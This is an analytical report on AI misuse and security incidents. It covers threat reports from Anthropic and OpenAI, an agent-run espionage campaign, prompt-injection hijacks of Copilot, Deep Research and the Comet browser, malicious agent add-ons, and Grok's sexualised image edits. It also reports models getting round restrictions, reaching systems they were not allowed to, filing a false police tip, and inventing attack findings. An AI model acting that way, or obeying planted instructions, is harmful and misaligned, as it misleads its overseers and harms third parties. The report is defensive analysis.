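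The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques remained 16, but the mix changed. Observations of capability development, which includes writing malware, fell by 12%, and observations of phishing fell by 8.6%. Searches for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, which suggests that more people were using Claude after breaking into a system.

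Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. There were about half as many accounts at medium risk or above as at low risk in the first period, and about 1.3 times as many in the second. If attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at finding the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for six months, although Anthropic was expanding its detection during the study. Changes in which accounts had enough detail to analyse could also have affected the result.

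The rise from 33% to 56% does not establish that the number of attackers using AI is growing, as the researchers describe it, though that may well be true. The rise is a change in the mix of the 832 accounts, which Anthropic chose from a larger number of bans because it knew enough about what their users had done. The study has no information about attackers whom Anthropic failed to notice. It also has no rate per user, so a company cannot use it to estimate what share of its future customers are likely to be criminals.

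### Why the interface did not predict risk

About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study does not compare these accounts with Claude Code's other users, so the figure does not show that people who use it are especially likely to be criminals. Agents tend to leave detailed records of what they did. If those records made accounts easier to match with ATT&CK, the selection method would have raised the percentage.

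The accounts' risk scores did not differ detectably by interface. This is compatible with the researchers' claim that scaffolds will distinguish the most dangerous attackers, because people who reach the model through the same interface can build different scaffolds around it. One Claude Code user may have it write a single script, while another connects it to hacking tools and has it run most of an attack.

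A few exceptional accounts could also have little effect on an average. Suppose 100 chat users and 100 Claude Code users all have a risk score of 46. If two of the Claude Code users build scaffolds that raise their scores to 100, that group's average rises only to 47.1. Real scores vary so much that a statistical test would probably miss this difference, even though the two highest-risk users are both in the Claude Code group.

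The claims are therefore compatible, but the evidence for the claim about scaffolds is weaker. It relies heavily on a single group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, that received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group was unusual because it had a scaffold that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack. ATT&CK has no entries for that kind of autonomy, so the researchers could not count how many other accounts had similar scaffolds. In their data, high scores correlated with hands-on work inside a victim's network. They predict that scaffolds will become the better sign of risk as more people use AI for such work.

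The finding about interfaces also has limits. Because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, at most about 170 could have used only chat or only the programming interface, and real differences are hard to detect in groups that small. The sample also included only accounts that Anthropic had banned, so an agent might turn more people into attackers, or make their attacks succeed more often, without raising the average score in the sample.

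### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and concluded that it was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

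The group's scaffold divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude Code. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, a claim Claude could not check. A threat model could have included both tactics beforehand. The length and intensity of the campaign eventually led to its detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the following ten days.

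Anthropic estimates that Claude performed 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. The estimate doesn't measure responsibility for the result, since people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking, and decided what to steal.

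Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone could download, and its main technical achievement was getting Claude to operate them together.

The case is strong evidence that an agent can do much of the labour in a real intrusion, but weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have breached without AI. A well-resourced intelligence service already has skilled staff, so it may have gained more speed than ability, whereas a less experienced attacker could gain both.

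### Agents and stolen keys in 2026

Anthropic found less experienced attackers working in a similar way over the following year. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means using a model's outputs to train another model without permission.

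In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the operation, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One group with apparent links to Russian intelligence had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and kept its search for software flaws running while the members were away.

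These cases may not represent misuse in general, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity. "Most" therefore refers to the cases in the report, not to all attackers who use Claude. The company found no cyber misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards with greatly limiting such use. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been generally available for less than three months of the period, and access to Mythos was restricted.

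Several attackers avoided paying for AI by using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself. An API key identifies a customer's software to the developer, which bills the customer for its use. Criminals affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political organisations worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Another group obtained keys from an AI vendor through prompt injection, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

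Stolen keys undermine the common assumption in threat models that an account's activity belongs to its owner. The French-speaking activist rotated among keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' normal use. A summary of one account would mix an honest company's work with a criminal's. Banning the account would cut off the victim while the attacker moved to another key. Developers therefore need to look for sudden changes in how a customer uses a model, and customers need to protect their keys like passwords.

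### OpenAI's view: new tools, old methods

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and by October 2025 had disrupted more than 40 networks misusing its models. It said these networks had repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. In its cyber cases, OpenAI found no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive abilities. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the attackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

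The operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 mostly fit this description. One scam network in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted them, and human scammers using ChatGPT later pressed them for larger and larger payments. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, but AI let the scammers write fluent messages in a language that some of them did not speak. OpenAI thinks the advertisements were important in drawing people in.

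Something similar applies to propaganda. In the Rybar case, some posts from an AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views and others received almost none, probably because more popular accounts had posted the successful ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate false front built around a self-described Israeli think tank, with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The campaign apparently reached few people.

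In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign built on fake journalists and a Russian campaign in Latin America that had set up a fake research centre. Antoniuk's (2026) *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* reported that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local researchers, who seemed not to know that Russians were behind it. A threat model that covered only AI-written text would have missed this work, which was the part of the operation that looked most genuine.

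Google's threat intelligence team described a comparable pattern among users of its Gemini models in January 2025. Government-backed groups were using Gemini to work faster, but the team saw no sign that it had given them new abilities. By November 2025, the team was also reporting malware that called a language model while it ran, some of it still experimental. In February 2026, it reported a rise in attempts to copy Gemini's abilities through systematic questioning. OpenAI found a related problem that summer, in which the developer itself was the main target. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated its models into revealing reasoning that the company normally withholds.

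Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts differ partly because they cover different dates and products. OpenAI's statement about novel abilities is from October 2025, and the cyber cases behind it concern people who asked ChatGPT for help with code. Anthropic's later cases mostly involve agents that took actions themselves. OpenAI also focuses on whether the methods were new, while Anthropic emphasises how much of the work the AI did. GTG-1002, for example, used familiar tools and intrusion methods, but Claude did most of the work. A bank may find OpenAI's emphasis more useful for knowing which attacks to expect, but it should pay more attention to Anthropic's when deciding how quickly its security team must respond.

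An operation may continue even when a developer's safeguards work. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

### Are threat reports advertising?

Critics can reasonably suspect that companies publish these reports to promote themselves. A story about spies who rely on Claude makes the product look powerful and the company look vigilant. Anthropic ends its account of the espionage campaign by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. OpenAI's finding that its models gave attackers nothing new also makes those models look safe. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed accounts, probably from China,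 that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI called the wider debate legitimate, but it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The companies' reports include some embarrassing details. Anthropic disclosed that spies had fooled Claude with a cover story, and OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had not foreseen how people would misuse GPT-3. These admissions make it less likely that the companies invented cases, but the cases they published may still not be representative.

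Several cases have useful evidence from outside the developer that reported them. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a way of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later identified the same method in its Russian espionage case. The FBI publicly warned about scammers posing as lawyers who recover lost money, a scheme that OpenAI had found on ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers connected with the supposed Israeli think tank said their affiliations were false. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI linked it to people OpenAI had already banned.

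Most of this evidence confirms that an operation existed but doesn't show how much AI contributed to it. Activity on some Korean-language ChatGPT accounts overlapped with a hacking campaign that the security company Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the campaign's malware. A group that targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry is a partial exception, because the security company Volexity, which was tracking the group separately, mentioned language models in the title of its own report.

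GTG-1002 is harder to check. Anthropic's report on it does not name the victims or list technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could look for in their own records. The September 2026 report includes such traces for several groups, so a hospital or a ministry can find out whether those attackers reached its network. It still cannot check that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, because the evidence for that is in Anthropic's logs.

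## Incidents that exposed gaps in developers' threat models

Threat reports mostly cover misuse that a developer caught. Security researchers, journalists, regulators and belated internal reviews have uncovered other incidents that the safeguards missed. Readers can use these incidents to compare what a developer apparently assumed with what happened, and with what others had already warned about.

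| Incident | Who caused it | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "EchoLeak" in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Security researchers | No known victims |
| Hijacking of Perplexity's Comet browser (2025) | Security researchers | No reported victims |
| Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw (2026) | Criminals | Password-stealing software, with an unknown number of victims |
| Grok's image editing (late 2025 to early 2026) | Ordinary users | Sexual images of real people on a very large scale |
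| Data breach reported to Spain's regulator (2026) | An unidentified attacker using an agent | Altered personal data and exposed invoices |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (2026) | A model under test, with no attacker | One invented tip, which went to spam |

A developer may fail to foresee a threat, foresee it but rank it low or accept it, or take it seriously but defend against it poorly. Companies rarely publish their threat models, so some of the judgments below are informed guesses.

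### Early warnings about prompt injection

Planted text, a form of prompt injection, caused the first two incidents. People first warned about prompt injection in 2022. The security company Preamble says it privately told OpenAI about the problem that May. In September, the engineer Riley Goodside publicly posted examples of users' text overriding the instructions of applications built on GPT-3, and Willison gave the problem its name. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, an academic paper by Perez and Ribeiro, described it in November. These early attackers were the applications' own users, who could do little more than embarrass the owners.

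In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text planted on a web page could change how Microsoft's Bing Chat treated its user. They also used mock applications to show that a hostile email could make an assistant send the attack to the user's contacts. Two months later, Willison imagined an assistant that obeyed a stranger's email and forwarded its user's password-reset messages.

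By the spring of 2023, anyone building a product that read outside text could have known about this class of attack. It is much harder to know which combination of features will let an attack through, and the two hijackings differ in how much the developer still had to discover.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could make Copilot leak company data by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: the hostile email, Copilot's access to the company's content, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way for its answer to trigger a request to an outside server.

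The weak assumption concerned the mailbox, which stored emails from outside alongside the company's own messages. Copilot could therefore retrieve a stranger's email as background for an answer.

Microsoft had foreseen prompt injection. Its researchers had published a method for marking outside text in March 2024. Copilot also filtered out planted instructions and restricted outside links, but Aim's attack got past both defences.

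Microsoft had also received a much more specific warning in February 2024, when a researcher reported a flaw in the same product, described in *Trust No AI* (2024). A phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak did not need a click, so the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) counts it as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system.

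Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said it knew of no customers affected by an attack. It gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores apparently differ partly because Microsoft and the database's analysts disagreed about whether the leak crossed a trust boundary between security domains.

Microsoft took this threat seriously but defended against it poorly. Although the 2024 repair blocked one way to extract data, Copilot could still read strangers' text and private files together, and Aim found another way to get the data out.

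At about the same time, a similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, there is no evidence of a public campaign against victims. But the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected an attack.

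### Page content that took over the Comet browser

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, in July 2025. About two weeks later, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that an attacker could control the assistant through text on a web page. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration in which a user asks for a summary of a Reddit discussion. A hidden comment makes the assistant fetch the user's email address and a one-time login code from their inbox, then post both where the attacker can read them. The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account.

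Perplexity's Comet browser gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request. Perplexity seems to have assumed that a model asked to summarise a page would do only that. Older browser defences also relied on an outdated assumption. The same-origin policy, for example, generally prevents a script on one website from reading data on another, but it can't stop the user's own assistant from carrying data between two sites when it is logged in to both.

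Perplexity released a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The vulnerability appeared fixed by 13 August. After publishing its findings a week later, Brave discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack. In October, Perplexity described a layered defence that included classifiers and user confirmation for sensitive actions. Brave disclosed further browser flaws that month, and Willison (2025) could not tell whether the vendors had fixed them.

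Perplexity's repairs support Brave's finding, although Brave had a commercial reason to find fault with a rival. Chaikin and Sahib recommended treating page content as untrusted, checking each proposed action against the user's request, asking the user before sensitive steps, and keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later account of the same research, reports that OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in its Atlas browser. Some of this advice was already common practice. For example, OpenAI's Operator had been asking users to confirm emails and purchases since January 2025, six months before Comet's release.

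Willison (2025) was understandably unsurprised by Brave's discovery. More than two years earlier, Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated attacks on an assistant that read web pages. Perplexity may have defended against the threat poorly or ranked it too low. A low ranking seems more likely because Perplexity did not separate the page from the request at all, but only the company's internal records could confirm this.

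### OpenClaw and its third-party add-ons

OpenClaw, an agent framework that people instruct through messaging apps, became popular in January 2026. Its users can install add-ons, called skills, that let the agent do new tasks. In early February, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace and identified 341 (12%) as malicious. Many looked like useful tools but led users to install software that stole passwords. Almost anyone with a week-old account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, could publish a skill.

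The marketplace relied on the assumption that most people who shared add-ons meant well, or that users would spot those who did not. Deng and colleagues found similar trust in the OpenClaw software itself, which loaded add-ons without strictly checking their integrity and implicitly trusted replies from outside services. In one of their tests, a malicious skill silently replaced a legitimate one, so an ordinary request produced the result the attacker chose. Users could also switch off important protections, including signature checks on add-ons and the sandbox that isolates the agent's code from the rest of the computer.

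Deng and colleagues excluded "out-of-band social engineering", meaning deception that happens outside the system, from their threat model. That was reasonable for a technical paper, but many of the skills that Koi found relied on something close to such deception, because attackers had to persuade the user to install the harmful software. A developer that adopted the paper's list of threats unchanged could have missed the easiest attack.

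Criminals had been planting malicious packages in public code libraries for years, and OWASP's first list of language-model risks, from 2023, covered both supply chains and insecure plugins. OpenClaw's maintainers also warned users in its documentation that no setup was perfectly secure. They had therefore foreseen the general danger and left much of it for users to manage. This was defensible when OpenClaw was one programmer's experiment for other programmers, but much less so once many non-programmers had installed it, because they were poorly placed to judge an add-on's code.

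In February, the maintainers let users report suspicious skills and began scanning uploads with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. They acknowledged that scanning would not catch everything. A skill can do harm through instructions written in plain English, which a scanner designed to recognise malicious code may miss.

### Grok's image editing

The incident with the most known victims required only a chatbot, not an agent. In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children.

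The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not examine the requests, so its total includes an unknown number of images made with consent or from pictures that were already sexualised. Even if most of the images were of these kinds, the number of victims would be very large.

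xAI had plainly thought of this misuse, because its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of a person's likeness. It had also had recent warnings about its own product. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs on X. In August, a journalist at The Verge found that Grok's video tool produced topless footage of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity.

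The company appears to have relied on punishing users after they misused Grok. In early January, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Punishing users may deter some of them, but it does not remove images that others have already copied. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the function in place. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters later found that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented.

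By then, Britain's Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, the European Commission had opened another on 26 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok.

xAI foresaw the threat but either accepted it or ranked it far too low. A poor defence was also part of the problem, and xAI was not alone in having one, since WIRED reported in December that people had made similar bikini images with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. The difference was that Grok worked inside a social network. A user of an ordinary image editor sees the result and then decides whether to publish it. Grok published its replies itself, beneath the victim's own post, so even this "chatbot" incident involved one action that no person reviewed.

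### The breach reported to Spain's regulator

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach in which an attacker had apparently used an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent first looked for vulnerabilities in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for further weaknesses on its own and was eventually able to alter personal data and view invoices.

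The AEPD cautioned that its information came from the affected organisation and still needed analysis. It said the attacker had used a well-known language model, which it did not name, but that this did not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider. It also cautioned that one notification could not establish a trend, though it called this one a significant sign that such attacks were no longer theoretical. Headlines such as *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) are easy to misread as describing the first such breach to occur, but earlier victims may not have recognised the attacker as an agent or may not have reported the breach.

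Anthropic had described a much larger agent-run intrusion campaign ten months earlier, so the threat was not new. But it is impossible to say what failed here, or whose failure it was. If the attacker used a model on a developer's servers, the developer's monitoring may have missed the attack or noticed it late. If the attacker downloaded an open model and ran it privately, no developer could have monitored it. The flaw may instead have been in the victim's threat model. The successful login suggests that the attacker had a working password or bypassed the login check, and an organisation can be vulnerable to either without AI being involved.

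In October, the AEPD advised people who use agents to set clear limits, avoid permanent authorisations and review the agent's memory and history, as Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported. This advice protects well against an outsider who hijacks someone's agent, but it would have done little for the organisation in the September case, because the agent belonged to the attacker, who had no reason to limit it.

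### A false police tip with no attacker

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had tried to deceive the police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

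Anthropic had considered that the model might do harm, and its instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and any destructive submission. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". When the model sent the tip, it left the name and contact fields blank, which is consistent with the ban on personal data. Because the instructions listed only forbidden actions, they allowed anything their writers had not thought to forbid. Restricting the model to a set of approved actions, such as reading pages and filling in forms without sending them, would have prevented the tip.

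The police website marked the message as spam, so homicide investigators never received it. The police did not explain why it was marked as spam. Anthropic cannot take credit for stopping the message, because the filter was not its own.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they learned of it on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. In a statement, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards so that similar incidents could not affect city systems without the city's knowledge. The police found no sign of a breach of their own systems.

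The delay was partly due to what Anthropic looked for first. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, where it expected the most serious incidents. Anthropic looked only later for milder cases in which a model had affected a real website. This order was sensible, but it meant that models doing ordinary tasks with live internet access received less scrutiny than models Anthropic had asked to attack something.

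Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude models into four categories and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The models submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached restricted data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs they came from, so outsiders cannot tell how common they were.

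Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence does not explain the police tip well, because no restriction stood in the way. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model treated a real form as an exercise, and training it to respect restrictions would not necessarily prevent that mistake.

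In response, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such actions. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic tested them only on cases it already knew about. Offline tests may also give a less accurate picture of what customers' agents will do. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent behaved differently on imitation sites than on real ones.

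This incident was an accident, not misuse, and the general danger was well known. OpenAI's 2025 test of Operator had already recorded an email to the wrong recipient, and Anthropic's guidance on agents had listed filing mass complaints through website forms as an example of misuse. Anthropic had foreseen that a malicious person might flood an official form with false reports, but its defence was poor and did not stop its own test from sending one. This is worrying for threat modellers because someone with bad intentions could have asked for a thousand such tips, and a rule that let one through by accident would probably have let through the rest.

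### Recurring patterns

Several of these systems trusted content because of the channel it came through. Copilot retrieved a stranger's email from the company's mailbox, Comet processed a stranger's comment as part of a page its user had opened, and OpenClaw users found malware in the project's own marketplace. In all three, an attacker could put material into a channel that seemed to belong to someone else. A team can look for this weakness before release by checking who can write to each channel.

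Permissions were also wider than the task required. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser needs to open the user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. Likewise, inventing example tasks in the Philadelphia test did not require the ability to send a form to the police. Narrower permissions would have helped in both cases even if the model had misunderstood everything it read, so this is the most practical pattern to fix.

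A safeguard that examined only wording would have had trouble catching the police tip, because the same text would be harmless in a short story. The tip became a false report when the model submitted it. Copilot's leak was similar, because the answer did its damage by triggering a request to an outside server. In both cases, the danger lay in the effect of the output, and the existing checks missed it. The evidence that the companies tested their models' text and neglected the models' actions is thin, since neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has published a full account of what it tested beforehand.

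Some misuse would have been easier to recognise over a series of requests. The Spanish attacker's agent searched for weaknesses, logged in and ran a second search, all of which security testers do legitimately. A person asking Grok to change someone's clothes could be editing their own photograph, but an account that made the same request about dozens of strangers would look much more suspicious. This pattern has weaker support than the others because nobody has published the Spanish agent's logs, and many of the requests to Grok were unacceptable on their own, so xAI didn't need to see a series of them to identify the misuse.

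In several cases, people found the problem only after the product had been released. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been available to customers for nine months when it sent the tip, and Anthropic didn't notice for another ten weeks. Brave found the flaw in Comet in only about two weeks, but Perplexity's users already had the browser.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and did not find the incident until August.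 It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no other case as serious.

Grok is an exception to this pattern. Its images appeared in public, and journalists and victims noticed them almost immediately. xAI was slow to act, and better monitoring would not have fixed that.

### Hindsight and the attacks nobody hears about

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were not told how the war ended. Searching for old warnings after an incident creates the same problem. A search for warnings about Comet, for example, will miss the many warnings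 about things that never happened.

Developers have also acted on warnings that turned out to be misleading. For example, OpenAI initially limited the length of GPT-3's answers to hinder propagandists. A company that treated every published attack as urgent would spend a lot of effort on defences like this.

A fairer test is whether the developer had a specific warning and a practical remedy at the time. The criticism of Perplexity is well founded by this standard, because researchers had shown the attack on a similar product and a competitor was already asking users to confirm sensitive actions. The case against xAI is stronger, since the reports concerned Grok itself and the company was able to announce a restriction within weeks. Microsoft deserves more sympathy because it acted on a specific warning, and Aim had to defeat several defences. There is no basis for blaming any developer in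 the Spanish case.

The choice of cases creates a further bias, because a review of incidents leaves out the threats that developers stopped. Suppose developers received good warnings about 100 threats and stopped 95 of them. If the other five became incidents, a review of those five would find an ignored or mishandled warning every time, even though developers had acted on the other 95 warnings. Six well-known incidents can show what kinds of gaps exist, but not how often developers fail.

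Prevented attacks rarely become public. Anthropic found little of the spam it had prepared for when it launched its computer use tool. Its new detection methods may have deterred spammers, few may have tried, or some may have gone unnoticed. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Comet flaw are partly successes too, because researchers reported all three before any known use against a victim. However, a customer could not rule out a ShadowLeak theft by checking its own network, because the theft would have left no trace there.

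## What audits, surveys and interviews show about security practice

Incidents show where a developer's defences failed, but little about how its teams normally work. Outside researchers have tried to learn this by reading what companies publish and questioning the people who build and test AI products.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 AI agents had made public by 31 December 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer and work without programming by the user. A product also needed a lot of public interest or a prominent developer, so the list favours large companies. It contains 12 chat products with tools, such as Claude Code, 5 browser agents, such as Comet, and 13 enterprise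 platforms, where businesses set up their own agents.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person checked every entry. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "None found" when they could find nothing, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

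| What the researchers looked for | What they found for the 30 agents |
| --- | --- |
| A system card about the agent itself | 4 had one |
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 disclosed none |
| Testing by third parties | No information for 23, documented tests for 3 |
| Technical guardrails | 9 had none documented |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 had one |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 reported them |

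The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to a case study in the same paper, only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had one, so the count apparently depended on how strictly the researchers defined a system card. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, on the project's website, has a comparison that is fairer to developers of simpler products because it covers only the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Of these, 4 disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

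Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, giving 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of them. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandboxing. If the online shop built its refund agent on one of these seven, it would have to choose the agent's permissions itself, perhaps without any test results to guide it. The platform's developer would not know that the agent would handle refunds.

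The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging". That fairly describes the documents at the end of 2025, but some of the counts are probably out of date. The companies that have since published more may also be the ones that had already published the most. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card has detailed results on prompt injection, and Anthropic was already at the top of the Index.

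The Index also has limited value for studying misuse. Its safety fields record whether a company published safety information, not whether its threat model was good, so a developer could fill in every one without having considered the charity fraudster.

### What teams that build agents say about security

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams of agent builders and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They focused on the 86 survey responses about agents that were in production or on trial with real users.

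The interviewed teams prioritized quality and correctness over security. They mostly expected the restrictions they had placed on their agents for reliability to provide security too. One team's agent investigated software failures but could only write reports for engineers, who decided what to change. Other teams confined an agent to a sandbox, or gave it the same permissions as the employee using it. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served a company's own staff.

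These restrictions limit what an attacker could do with a hijacked agent, whatever the team's reason for adding them. But a team that added them for reliability may lift them once a better model makes fewer mistakes. If engineers then let the agent take fifty steps or edit the database itself, they could remove their main defence against prompt injection without anyone having discussed an attacker. Restrictions chosen for reliability may also fail to protect confidential data, which about 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved. An agent that can only read a database can still repeat its contents to the wrong person.

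The study received gifts from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, and some of the researchers worked at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The sample is a bigger concern than the funding, because a sponsor that sells AI would have little reason to want the finding about security. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Survey questions were optional, so the 68% comes from 60 answers. Nobody inspected the agents to check what the teams said. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

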